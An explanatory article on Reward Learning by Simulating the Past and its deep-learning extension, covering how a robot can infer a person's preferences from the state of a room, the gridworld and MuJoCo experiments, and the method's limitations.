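# Deep RLSP: learning what people want from the state of the world

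## How can the state of a room show what its owner wants?

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is an algorithm that infers a person's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* and tested it in small simulated rooms. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) described Deep RLSP, which uses deep learning to apply the same idea to simulated robots.

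In the standard example, a household robot is in a room with an intact vase. Its owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase, which is on the shortest path. A robot that follows her instruction literally will break the vase. The robot can already predict this, but nothing in its instructions makes it a bad outcome, so better foresight would not help.

Some vocabulary makes the problem exact. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, and the state in which the robot first finds the room is the *observed state*, s₀. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* scores states, and a reinforcement learning agent looks for a policy that makes the total score high. In RLSP the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers that summarise a state, such as the count of broken vases:

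r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. Alice's instruction amounts to a weight of 1 on being at the purple door and 0 on everything else. Her actual preferences also include a weight of −1 on broken vases.

Omissions like hers are common. A complete reward function would have to cover what the robot should do and the far larger set of things it should not do, and people rarely think of the prohibitions because their surroundings already satisfy them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had made a similar point with a vase. A designer can penalize breaking that vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes an imaginary robot waiter that earns one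 point for each dish it serves. Because this rewards speed but not cleanliness, the waiter may track oil onto the furniture. It may also split one dish into several to earn more points.

RLSP relies on the fact that Alice was living in the room before the robot arrived. She has been arranging it to suit herself, or at least not ruining it, so s₀ is evidence of her preferences. People often make this kind of inference. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, point out that someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards will step carefully, even if they have never seen one before. The visitor can infer that whoever took the trouble to stack the cards cares about them.

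*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and it normally requires demonstrations, in which the learner watches a person act. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes the observed state among several other sources of evidence about reward, such as demonstrations, comparisons between two behaviours, physical corrections and switching a robot off. Alice does not have to do anything extra to supply the state, or even intend to communicate. However, the robot sees only the result of her actions, not the actions themselves. IRL is ambiguous even with full demonstrations, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats this ambiguity as one of the field's foundational problems. A single state narrows the possibilities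 less than a demonstration would.

### An invented example with numbers

Suppose Alice either values the vase, is indifferent to it or wants it broken, and the robot begins by giving each possibility a probability of one third. The vase stands where she often walks. If she values it, the chance that it is still intact when the robot arrives is 0.98. If she is indifferent, she takes the shortest route and sometimes knocks it over, so the chance falls to 0.50. If she wants it broken, the chance is 0.05. These figures are made up for illustration.

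The robot sees an intact vase. For each hypothesis about what Alice wants, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the chance of seeing an intact vase if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the total. The equal priors cancel, which leaves 0.98/1.53, 0.50/1.53 and 0.05/1.53, or about 0.64, 0.33 and 0.03. The robot can nearly rule out that Alice wants the vase broken. It should lean towards thinking she values it, though there is still about a one-in-three chance that she is indifferent.

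If the vase were instead in a far corner, it would survive with probability 0.99 whether Alice values it or is indifferent, because she would never pass it. Even if she wanted it broken, the detour would probably not be worth making, so the probability might be 0.93.

| Alice's attitude | Intact, vase on her route | Belief afterwards | Intact, vase in far corner | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
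| Values it | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Indifferent | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Wants it broken | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The robot sees an intact vase in both rooms, but it learns almost nothing from the one in the second. An observation is informative to the extent that Alice's different possible preferences would have led to different states. Effort matters for the same reason. Shah and Krasheninnikov contrast an intact vase with a dusty one. A vase gathers dust under almost any preferences Alice might have, so dust is not evidence that she likes dust.

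A robot can tell from the state of a room whether people avoid a carpet only if walking on it leaves marks. In the vase room, Alice's walking leaves no mark on the carpet, so s₀ would look the same whatever she thought of carpets. Jeon and colleagues describe a pristine carpet that lies across one of two routes to a goal, where the robot can reasonably conclude that people have been avoiding it.

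### From the example to an algorithm

The chances in the table came from nowhere. RLSP calculates them, and for that it needs a model of how Alice behaves under any given reward function. The model is that she is *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. In symbols,

π(a | s, θ) = exp Q(s, a; θ) / Σ exp Q(s, a′; θ)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to her, and Q is, roughly, the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and carries on in the same slightly noisy way. If one action is worth 3 units more than another, she is about 20 times as likely to take it. If it is worth 0.1 more, she chooses almost at random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a form of noisy optimality and lists it among the three models of behaviour that most IRL algorithms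 assume.

A *trajectory* τ is a sequence of states and actions. The *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state. Given both the dynamics and the model of Alice, the probability of one complete past is a product:

p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × the product, over all steps, of π(action | state, θ) × p(next state | state, action)

The robot did not see the past, only its end. So RLSP adds up the probabilities of every past that could have ended there:

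p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all trajectories τ of T steps that end in s₀

T is the *horizon*, the number of time steps into the past that the algorithm simulates. This sum is the likelihood of the observed state, and it plays the part that 0.98, 0.50 and 0.05 played above, except that θ can now take any value instead of three. RLSP looks for the weights that make the likelihood as large as possible:

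θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

In the experiments Shah and colleagues also placed a Gaussian prior on the weights.

The algorithm searches by gradient ascent, starting with some weights and repeatedly nudging them in the direction that raises the likelihood. This direction can be understood as an average of the changes that IRL would make to the weights if each possible past were a demonstration that Alice had given. Each past counts in proportion to its probability given s₀ and the current weights. In a world without chance events, the change for a single past is the features along that past minus the features that Alice's policy would be expected to produce from the same starting point under the current weights.

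The difficulty is that there are too many possible pasts to consider one by one. With five actions to choose from, twenty steps allow about 95 trillion sequences of actions. In a small environment, dynamic programming avoids listing them all. Many pasts run through the same states, so the algorithm can move forward one time step at a time and store, for each state, the total probability of having arrived there and a running total for the gradient.

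But it has to keep an entry for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables used to describe the world. Rawat and Rust explain that a grid with N points along each of d dimensions has Nᵈ states, a problem the mathematician Richard Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Ten readings from a robot's joints, each rounded to one of 100 values, give 10²⁰ states. The exact sum is infeasible to compute for anything much larger than a toy room, so Deep RLSP uses learned models to sample likely pasts instead.

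### The gridworld tests

A gridworld is a simulated floor plan of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. Shah and colleagues built five kinds. Each has a true reward, a specified reward that in most cases leaves something out, a starting state for Alice and the state s₀ in which the robot takes over. Letting the robot maximise the inferred reward by itself would have been a poor test, because that reward is very likely to score s₀ highest and the robot could do well by standing still. The researchers therefore added the two sets of weights together:

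final weights = inferred weights + λ × specified weights

They tuned the trade-off λ separately for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with.

The simplest of those was to follow the specified reward alone. Another subtracted a penalty for any difference between the current features and those of s₀. The most sophisticated was *relative reachability*, a method for penalizing side effects that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues described in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It measures how easily the agent can still reach each possible state, compares this with a baseline in which the agent had done nothing, and penalizes the agent for the average loss of reachability. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because the agent can never again reach any state in which the vase is intact.

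| Gridworld | Specified reward alone | Penalty on deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
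| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the room with the vase, RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walks around the vase. It also mistakenly gives carpets a small positive weight, because the paths Alice could have taken to her own door usually crossed a carpet.

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for deviations from s₀ breaks the train at once, because a broken train stops moving and its position then no longer drifts away from s₀. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent with this sort of penalty would resist every source of change, including other people. Krakovna and colleagues showed the same problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent penalized for differences from the starting state takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it. Relative reachability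 avoids the problem because it does not penalize the train's movement, which would have happened without the robot. RLSP avoids it by giving the train's position no weight, since a preference about that position does not help to explain s₀.

RLSP does better than penalty methods in the apple and battery worlds. The apple world has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples in s₀. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so it gives the robot no instruction. A penalty can only subtract from that reward, so a robot with only penalties has no reason to pick apples. RLSP searches for a reward that would make two apples in the basket likely. It infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, so the robot continues harvesting.

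In the battery world, the train stops after ten time steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries and one is left. In the easy version, the specified reward covers both the running train and the purple door. Both penalties treat using a battery as damage, but if the penalty is small enough, the reward for a running train outweighs it. Krakovna and colleagues intended their penalty to allow this, so that an agent whose task is to make an omelette would still break the eggs. The hard version removes the train from the specified reward, so nothing outweighs the penalty, whatever its size, and the train runs down. RLSP infers the missing goal from s₀, where one battery has gone and the train is still running. The robot fetches the other battery and waits at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery.

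RLSP also wrongly infers that Alice dislikes batteries, since disliking batteries and wanting the train to run would explain the scene almost equally well. Neither penalty is meant to discover tasks, so they could hardly have passed the test in the apple world. Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show the properties of their own method. The results are good evidence that the idea can work when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence about how often those assumptions hold.

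The far-away vase repeats the second half of the invented example. It stands well off Alice's route but directly on the robot's. Both penalties protect it because they penalize breakage regardless of what Alice did. RLSP finds no plausible past in which she would have broken it, so it gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase and breaks it. Lindner and colleagues consider this the right conclusion from the evidence and describe the room as demonstrating what cannot be learned from s₀.

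Oddly, the failure disappears when the robot knows less about where Alice started. The results in the table assume that it knows her starting state. When the researchers instead used a uniform distribution over all starting states, RLSP had to consider that she might have begun at the purple door, where her shortest path ran through the vase. The intact vase then counted as evidence of her preferences, and the robot avoided it. The same change removed the spurious preference for carpets.

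The horizon T matters more, and errors in it do less damage to learning prohibitions than to learning tasks. If the algorithm assumes that Alice acted for less time than she did, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes that she acted for longer, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about it. In the invented example, if Alice had walked past the vase on ten separate occasions with the same odds each time, the probability that she values it would rise from 0.64 to above 0.99. But two apples in 100 time steps suggest someone who barely wants apples, so performance in the apple world falls.

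### What the inferred reward is for

That asymmetry fits the purpose of the method, which is to correct instructions that leave things out. Shah and colleagues describe using the state to "fill in the blanks". Shah did not intend the inferred reward to be a complete utility function for a machine to maximise. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, gives one reason, which is that the inferred reward has a "status quo bias" and strongly favours the world as it already is. If Alice's room is messy, the reward offers no incentive to tidy it, even when she has asked for that.

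An instruction usually requires some change, so the two rewards will conflict, and adding them together is only a rough compromise. Ideally, Shah and Krasheninnikov would have the robot notice the conflict and ask Alice what she wants. In the dissertation, the inferred reward is a starting belief that the robot revises as it interacts with her. The case against side-effect penalties also has limits, because the penalties protect things that Alice never had occasion to protect. But they also block changes she would welcome, so a robot that minimises its impact might buy a coffee rather than use her coffee maker.

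Shah and colleagues call two of their assumptions unrealistic, and any version for larger worlds has to relax them. The first is that the algorithm knows the environment's dynamics. RLSP can infer that Alice avoided breaking the vase only because it has an exact model in which vases break when someone walks into them and never mend. Without such a model, it is hard to tell which parts of s₀ Alice caused and which would have happened anyway.

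The second assumption is hand-coded features. The researchers gave the algorithm a count of broken vases, so it only had to find the sign and size of one weight. A single state does not contain enough information to identify broken vases as a relevant feature. Lindner and colleagues note that if the reward could be any function of the state, the algorithm might well settle on a degenerate one that assigns 1 to s₀ and 0 to every other state. That reward explains the observation very well but is useless in any other state.

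## How does Deep RLSP reconstruct a past that it cannot enumerate?

Deep RLSP samples a likely past by starting at s₀, guessing which action led there, guessing which state came before that action, and repeating until it has a past of T steps. Lindner and Shah compare this with the usual way of simulating the future, in which a policy picks an action, a dynamics model predicts the next state, and the two alternate. Sampling is enough because the gradient that RLSP climbs is an average, which a reasonable number of random draws can estimate.

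### The gradient as an average over pasts

The average comes from differentiating ln p(s₀ | θ), the log-likelihood that RLSP maximises. The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of ln p. Applying this to each past that ends in s₀ gives

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ [p(τ | θ) / p(s₀ | θ)] ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The ratio in square brackets is p(τ | s₀, θ), the probability that τ happened given the final state s₀. The sum therefore averages ∇ ln p(τ | θ), the IRL gradient for a single past, over possible pasts.

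Shah and colleagues derive this inner gradient exactly. The dynamics do not depend on θ, so only the probabilities of Alice's choices contribute. Let F(s) be the total features that the current policy produces on average from state s until time 0. Then

∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σ f(sₜ) − F(s₋ₜ) + chance correction

where the sum runs over all the states of τ, and s₋ₜ stands for the first of them, T steps before s₀. If the past contains more of some feature than the current policy would have produced from the same start, the weight on that feature goes up.

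The chance correction accounts for events that Alice did not control. At each step it adds the average of F over all the states that could have come next and subtracts F for the state that did. IRL can usually omit this correction because good and bad luck cancel out over many demonstrations, but they don't when the evidence is a single final state.

Suppose Alice has to toss a coin, it lands heads, and the only feature counts heads. The observed past contains 1 head and the current policy produces 0.5 on average, so the first two terms come to +0.5, which on its own would wrongly indicate that she likes heads. The correction is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which brings the total to zero, as it should be because she had no choice to make.

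Deep RLSP drops the correction. This doesn't change the estimate in a deterministic environment, where each state and action lead to only one possible next state and the correction is exactly zero. In an environment with chance events, the estimate would tend to count luck as preference, as it does with the coin.

### Sampling a past from its end

The remaining problem is to draw pasts from p(τ | s₀, θ). One could run the policy forward from many starting points and keep the runs that end in s₀. With joint angles and velocities that vary continuously, practically none would end there. Deep RLSP samples in the other direction, using the factorisation

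p(τ | s₀, θ) = the product, over steps t = −1, −2, …, −T, of p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, θ) × p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ, θ)

This relies on the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Events before sₜ₊₁ can affect later ones only through sₜ₊₁, so once the algorithm has a value for sₜ₊₁, the states after it (including s₀) add no information about what came before.

The first factor is the *inverse policy*, which predicts the most recent action from the state it led to. The second is the *inverse environment dynamics*, which predicts the previous state from the current state and that action. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a paper on learned models for robot control, calls this second kind of function "backward dynamics". In robotics, "inverse dynamics" usually means inferring the action from the states before and after it.

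The two inverse models need different training data. Suppose Alice is at a junction of two corridors. How likely she is to have just stepped east rather than north depends on what she wants, because that affects which way she tends to come from. The inverse policy therefore changes whenever θ does, so Lindner and Shah keep training it on transitions from the current policy. But if Alice did step east, she was previously one square to the west, whatever her preferences, so they can train the inverse environment dynamics on random behaviour.

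That separation is not perfect. If the vase is broken now, it may have been broken or intact one step ago. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each earlier state depends partly on Alice's behavior: how often she visits that state and how often she takes the given action there. This dependence disappears only when the current state and the action leave just one possible earlier state.

### From samples to an update

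Deep RLSP estimates the two remaining terms of the gradient with two sets of trajectories. The backward set starts at s₀ and uses the inverse models to go back T steps. The forward set starts from the earliest states that the backward set reached and runs the current policy for T steps in the simulator. The estimate is

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ average feature counts of the backward trajectories − average feature counts of the forward trajectories

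The inverse models are meant to describe the same behaviour as the policy and the dynamics, only in reverse. The two sets of trajectories can still differ, because every backward trajectory ends in s₀ by construction, whereas a forward trajectory can end anywhere the policy takes it. If the current reward already makes s₀ a typical outcome, the two sets look alike, so the difference is close to zero and learning stops.

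In the vase room, for example, suppose T = 3, so that each trajectory has four states, and there are two features, one for an intact vase and one for a broken vase. The vase is intact in s₀. Vases in this world never mend, so it must have been intact in all the earlier states too, and the backward counts are (4, 0). If the current policy breaks the vase halfway, its trajectory has two states with an intact vase and two with a broken one, so the forward counts are (2, 2).

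The difference is (2, −2). At the learning rate of 0.01 that Lindner and Shah used, θ changes by (0.02, −0.02). This raises the total reward for keeping the vase intact throughout by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. The total for breaking it halfway through stays the same because the two changes cancel. For a Boltzmann-rational agent in a deterministic world, this multiplies the odds of the first path relative to the second by e^0.08, an increase of about 8%.

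One update improves the policy only slightly, but the next update starts from that improved policy. If the policy later keeps the vase intact in nine runs out of ten and breaks it halfway through the tenth, the forward counts average (3.8, 0.2). The difference shrinks to (0.2, −0.2), so the step is a tenth of its earlier size. Once the policy always keeps the vase intact, the gradient is zero.

Deep RLSP produces a single set of weights and does not show how many others would have explained s₀ nearly as well. Shah and colleagues tried sampling from the full range of plausible weights in their gridworlds. A robot that knew this range could tell which preferences were still uncertain and ask Alice about them. In initial experiments, sampling was slower and noisier than following the gradient, so they did not pursue it.

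### Where the features come from

In the gridworlds, the researchers supplied a count of broken vases. But a simulated robot's state is a list of joint positions and velocities, and nobody has specified which combinations matter. The obvious deep learning solution would be to have a neural network map states directly to rewards.

The mathematics would allow the reward to be a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the IRL gradient for reward functions in general and treats the weighted sum as a special case. In the general version, the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters replaces the features.

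Deep RLSP can't represent the reward with a flexible enough network, because every backward trajectory ends in s₀ and the network could settle on a degenerate function that rewards only being in that state. A policy trained on that function would make s₀ a very likely outcome, which is all that the likelihood measures.

Lindner and Shah therefore keep the reward as a weighted sum and learn only the features with a neural network. They use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns a state into a list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the state from that list. A second term in the training objective keeps the numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which encourages the encoder to give similar states similar numbers. After training, the encoder's output φ(s) takes the place of the hand-coded f(s):

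r(s) = θ · φ(s)

A weighted sum of these numbers cannot have an isolated peak. If the reward rises as one of them increases towards its value in s₀, it keeps rising beyond that value. A reward for s₀ alone would need a feature that happened to peak there, and the encoder learns its features from random behaviour, not from s₀. Because the reward keeps rising, the policy may produce more of a feature than the backward trajectories contain. The difference in feature counts then changes sign, which lowers the weight.

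An autoencoder learns whatever features help it rebuild states, and these need not be the ones people care about. Because the reward is a weighted sum of these features, no choice of θ can express "balanced on one leg" exactly if it corresponds to a more complicated combination of them. The method relies on some weighted sum being close enough.

### The training loop

Deep RLSP needs five components, and it learns four of them.

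| Component | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Feature encoder | turns a state into numbers | variational autoencoder trained on random behaviour |
| Policy | chooses an action in a state | soft actor-critic, trained on the current reward |
| Dynamics | gives the next state | the simulator |
| Inverse policy | guesses the action just taken | supervised learning on runs of the current policy |
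| Inverse environment dynamics | guesses the previous state | supervised learning, at first on random behaviour |

Training begins with a robot that acts at random in the simulator. This produces data without human input, which are enough to train the encoder and a first version of the inverse environment dynamics. Each recorded transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, so each inverse model can learn to predict a part of the transition that is hidden from it.

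The algorithm then goes through the following steps repeatedly:

1. Soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, trains the policy on the current reward. It maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, which makes the policy approximately Boltzmann-rational, like the model of Alice.
2. The policy runs in the simulator, and the inverse policy trains on the transitions.
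3. The inverse models generate backward trajectories from s₀, and the policy generates forward trajectories from the states where those begin.
4. The difference in average feature counts, multiplied by the learning rate, changes θ.

The simulator computes each forward step, but a neural network predicts each backward step, and the predicted action may not lead from the predicted earlier state to the next one. Lindner and Shah relabel these steps with the simulator, which starts from the predicted earlier state, applies the predicted action and computes the state that follows. They add the corrected transition to the training data, so the models train more on the regions that their own predictions lead to.

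Errors also accumulate, because each guess starts from the previous one. Lindner and Shah therefore start with a horizon of T = 1 and gradually increase it to 10, each time waiting until the gradient is small. At T = 1, the inverse models only need to reconstruct the last action before s₀. By the time the horizon is longer, the policy already behaves sensibly near s₀ and has produced training data from there.

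A more recent paper, *LeHami* (2026), gives some idea of how quickly backward predictions deteriorate. It describes running a learned model backwards on videos of simulated pendulums. The model recovered the angle as well backwards as forwards. Its velocity estimates were more accurate than those of both comparison methods up to 20 steps back on a pendulum that conserves energy, but only up to 10 on one driven by a motor. The model was given the true motor torques for the earlier steps, whereas Deep RLSP has to estimate the actions as well as the states.

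Deep RLSP uses a simulator, which relaxes RLSP's requirement of known dynamics but does not remove it. Deep RLSP does not need a table of transition probabilities, but it must be able to start the robot in any state the inverse models produce and run it from there. This is easy in software, but a physical robot would first have to get into that state, which might be mid-stride.

### Where the past began

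RLSP's formula for the probability of a past includes the probability of its first state. If Alice's basket was empty when she started, two apples in it now are evidence that she picked two. Deep RLSP does not use the distribution of starting states. Its inverse models give the same predictions for a given state whether it came one step after the start or a hundred, and a backward trajectory can begin in any state they produce.

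The gridworld experiments had already shown that not knowing the starting state can weaken the evidence about what a person wants. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting state in the apple world with a uniform distribution, the robot still harvested apples, but RLSP put a smaller positive weight on apples in the basket. One or two of the apples might have been there all along, in which case Alice had picked fewer and presumably cared less about them.

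In the extreme case, this permits a degenerate solution in which nothing happened. The inverse models predict that the world was in s₀ at every earlier step and that the agent did nothing. The forward trajectories then start in s₀ too, and they stay there if the current policy also does nothing. The backward and forward trajectories have identical feature counts, so the gradient is zero and the algorithm stops without learning why anyone would want s₀. A known starting distribution would give such a past a low probability if s₀ were an unlikely starting state.

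How serious the problem is depends on s₀. A vase can stand on a table for years without anyone's help, so "nothing happened" explains it well. But a running robot's state includes its velocity, and a body moving forward at speed cannot have been in the same position one step earlier. Physics therefore rules out a past in which nothing happened, even if the algorithm has no information about how the run began.

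Lindner and Shah also tried to restore the missing information with a heuristic that weights each backward trajectory by how well it fits what is known about the starting states. Trajectories with implausible starts then count for less in the gradient, but the weighting made little difference to the results.

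## What did Deep RLSP achieve, and how much was due to simulating the past?

Deep RLSP trained a simulated cheetah to run and, less skillfully, to balance on one leg, with 1 to 50 observed states as its only evidence of the task. At best, the cheetah ran a little over half as well as one trained on the true reward. A simpler method that ignores the past did far better at running backwards, so the running scores are poor evidence that simulating the past helps. The gridworld results and the balancing skill are better evidence.

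### How the tests worked

Lindner and Shah ran the main tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. They used three simulated bodies: an inverted pendulum (a cart that has to keep a pole upright), a half-cheetah (a flat, two-legged runner) and a hopper (which has a single leg).

For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, which for the cheetah is mainly its speed in the chosen direction. They then ran this policy and sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from the runs. Deep RLSP received those states but not the true reward. After it inferred a reward, they trained a policy on that reward for much longer and scored the policy on the true one. They repeated each test with three random seeds, so the three runs differed only in their random choices.

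Deep RLSP could greatly reduce the human effort needed. Lindner and Shah mention an earlier method that learns from people's choices between pairs of video clips and needed 750 comparisons to make the cheetah run forward. But producing the observed states for the Deep RLSP experiments required an expert that already had the true reward.

Deep RLSP also had information that a robot entering Alice's room would lack, because the states it was given include velocities as well as positions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, six of the 11 numbers in the hopper's state are velocities, including its forward speed. A single state taken in mid-hop therefore shows which way the hopper is moving and how fast, which a photograph would not.

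The algorithm also had the simulator, and on the pendulum it had examples of successful balancing. A random policy drops the pole almost at once, so the inverse models would have learned very little about balancing from random data. Lindner and Shah therefore added runs of an expert policy to the training data for this task. This makes the pendulum a weaker test of learning from s₀, because the models had already been trained on the behaviour they were supposed to reconstruct.

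The researchers compared Deep RLSP with three other methods:

- *AverageFeatures* skips the simulation of the past. It averages the learned features of the observed states and uses the result as the reward weights, so a state earns more reward the more it resembles them.
- *Waypoints* rewards resemblance to whichever observed state is the best match, instead of to their average. With one observed state, it is the same as AverageFeatures.
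- *GAIL*, or generative adversarial imitation learning, is an established imitation method. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert.

AverageFeatures is the most useful comparison because it uses the same kind of learned features as Deep RLSP and differs mainly in not reconstructing the past. GAIL received more information than Deep RLSP, since for every state given to Deep RLSP, it got a whole transition, including the expert's action. But GAIL normally learns from complete demonstrations, and 50 separate transitions are very few.

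### The scores

A *return* is the total reward over one run. The cheetah figures below are the best averages each method reached. The reference is the expert's return for the cheetah and the maximum possible score for the pendulum.

| Task | Method | Return | Reference | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, forward | Deep RLSP | 6,917 | about 13,300 | 52% |
| Cheetah, backward | Deep RLSP | 7,917 | about 13,300 | 60% |
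| Cheetah, backward | AverageFeatures | 12,829 | about 13,300 | 96% |
| Pendulum | Deep RLSP | 303 | 1,000 | 30% |

With Deep RLSP, the cheetah clearly learned to run in the right direction, while neither Waypoints nor GAIL learned to run well. But AverageFeatures nearly matched the expert at running backwards. Lindner and Shah conclude that a single state specifies running so well that an algorithm can infer the task without information about the dynamics beyond any in the learned features.

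The velocities probably explain this. If one of the learned features roughly tracks speed, its value is high in a state from a fast run, and AverageFeatures gives that feature a large weight. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, going faster always earns more, which is close to the true reward. Deep RLSP instead tries to match the features of the past it reconstructs. If its inverse models reconstruct a slower run than the real one, it will infer a weaker preference for speed.

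On the pendulum, AverageFeatures' policies drop the pole almost immediately. The goal is to keep the angle near the middle of its range, and a reward that increases with the features of s₀ may favour leaning to one side. Deep RLSP can search for other weights on the same features, and it sometimes finds weights that work.

"Sometimes" is an inference from the pendulum's average score of 303, which has a standard error of 299. According to the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* documentation, the agent scores one point for every time step the pole stays upright, up to 1,000 steps. Scores therefore cannot be negative, and three non-negative scores that average 303 can have a standard error of at most 303, which occurs when one score is 909 and the others are zero. A standard error of 299 is so close to that maximum that one seed must have scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing,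 for example 901, 4 and 4.

The average of 303 steps combines one run that nearly solved the task with two that failed, so it does not describe a typical policy. Another pendulum result, an average of 667 with a standard error of 333, fits two perfect runs and one failure. With so few seeds, neither result gives a reliable success rate. GAIL solved the pendulum consistently but did poorly on the cheetah.

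The hopper's score depends on what happens when it falls. In the standard version, a fall ends the run. Until then, the hopper earns one point per step for being upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for using large forces. Ignoring that penalty, a hopper that moves at 2 metres per second and falls after 50 steps earns 50 × (1 + 2) = 150, while one that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 1,000.

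In the experiment, Deep RLSP's policies hopped but often fell, while GAIL's stood still or toppled slowly, and GAIL scored higher. Lindner and Shah noticed that Deep RLSP's policies looked better in videos than their scores implied, so they evaluated the same policies in a version of the task where a fall brings a penalty but the run continues. Both Deep RLSP and AverageFeatures did much better in this version.

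The second version is a fairer test of whether the robot had learned that it should hop forward, but the standard version shows that it had not learned to do so safely. Neither version of the hopper task provides evidence that simulating the past helped, since AverageFeatures also benefited from the change.

### Where the past made a difference

Lindner and Shah also ran Deep RLSP in the gridworlds from the 2019 paper. They gave it the original hand-coded features, because random behaviour would not show that a purple door is important. Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour in every environment where the exact RLSP algorithm had done so. This suggests that sampling pasts works well enough in place of summing over all of them, at least in small worlds.

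AverageFeatures failed in several of the gridworlds, but some of these failures are less informative than others. Its failure in the room with the vase is due to how the researchers encoded the vase. The relevant feature counts broken vases. There are none in s₀, so AverageFeatures gives the feature a weight of zero and the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. If the feature had counted intact vases instead, the same method would have given it a positive weight.

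The battery world is a clearer example. In s₀, the train is running and one battery is left. AverageFeatures assigns reward to both, so it rewards the robot for keeping the battery that the train will soon need. A different encoding would not easily fix this, because the observed state does contain an unused battery. Knowing that Alice began with two batteries and used one to keep the train running suggests that continuing what she was doing matters more than resembling s₀.

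The other evidence comes from skills that have no obvious reward function. Lindner and Shah used DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied behaviours without a reward, to generate skills for the cheetah. They set aside the ones that were forms of running, which left two skills, moving slowly forward while balancing on the front leg and moving forward in large leaps.

Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of balancing from a single state, although the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground and Lindner and Shah say that the cheetah did not seem particularly good at balancing. The policies from AverageFeatures and Waypoints did not resemble the original skill at all. Since AverageFeatures had done so well at running, this is the best sign in the MuJoCo experiments that simulating the past helped. The comparison with GAIL was less clear.

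Jumping needed about 50 states, probably because a leap has a crouch, a take-off, a flight and a landing, whereas a balancing cheetah looks much the same throughout. A single state from the middle of the flight could also come from a running stride or a fall. Fifty states sample most of the movement, so fewer other behaviours would fit them all.

The researchers judged the skills by watching videos. They also tried to measure similarity by training a classifier to distinguish the learned policy from the original policy and seeing how quickly it succeeded. A close imitation should be harder to tell from the original, but the results were inconclusive. The claim that Deep RLSP imitated the skills better than AverageFeatures therefore depends on the researchers' own judgement of two skills on one simulated body.

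Other methods can learn behaviour from one state without reconstructing a past. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) describes agents that learned to manipulate objects when given a single goal state. That problem is somewhat different, because the agent only has to reach the state, not infer what someone was doing when it arose.

### Variants that did not work

Lindner and Shah got worse results with horizons of up to 30 steps than with 10, although a longer reconstructed past should contain more evidence about the agent's aims. This is probably because errors compound. A small mistake puts the model in a slightly wrong state, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

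How quickly such errors grow depends on the system. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks to predict simple three-variable systems and varied the systems' stability. In stable systems, where small disturbances die away, the prediction error soon levelled off. It grew rapidly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it became too large to plot. Across their experiments, the system's dynamics affected the error more than the network's design did.

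Their models predicted forwards. Predicting backwards can be harder because reversing time turns a stable system into an unstable one. Suppose friction shrinks the difference between two states by 10% at each step. In reverse, that difference grows by about 11% per step. An error in the final state would be almost 3 times as large after 10 backward steps and about 24 times as large after 30, even if the model made no further mistakes. A robot's movements are more complicated than this, but friction and damping have the same kind of effect on them.

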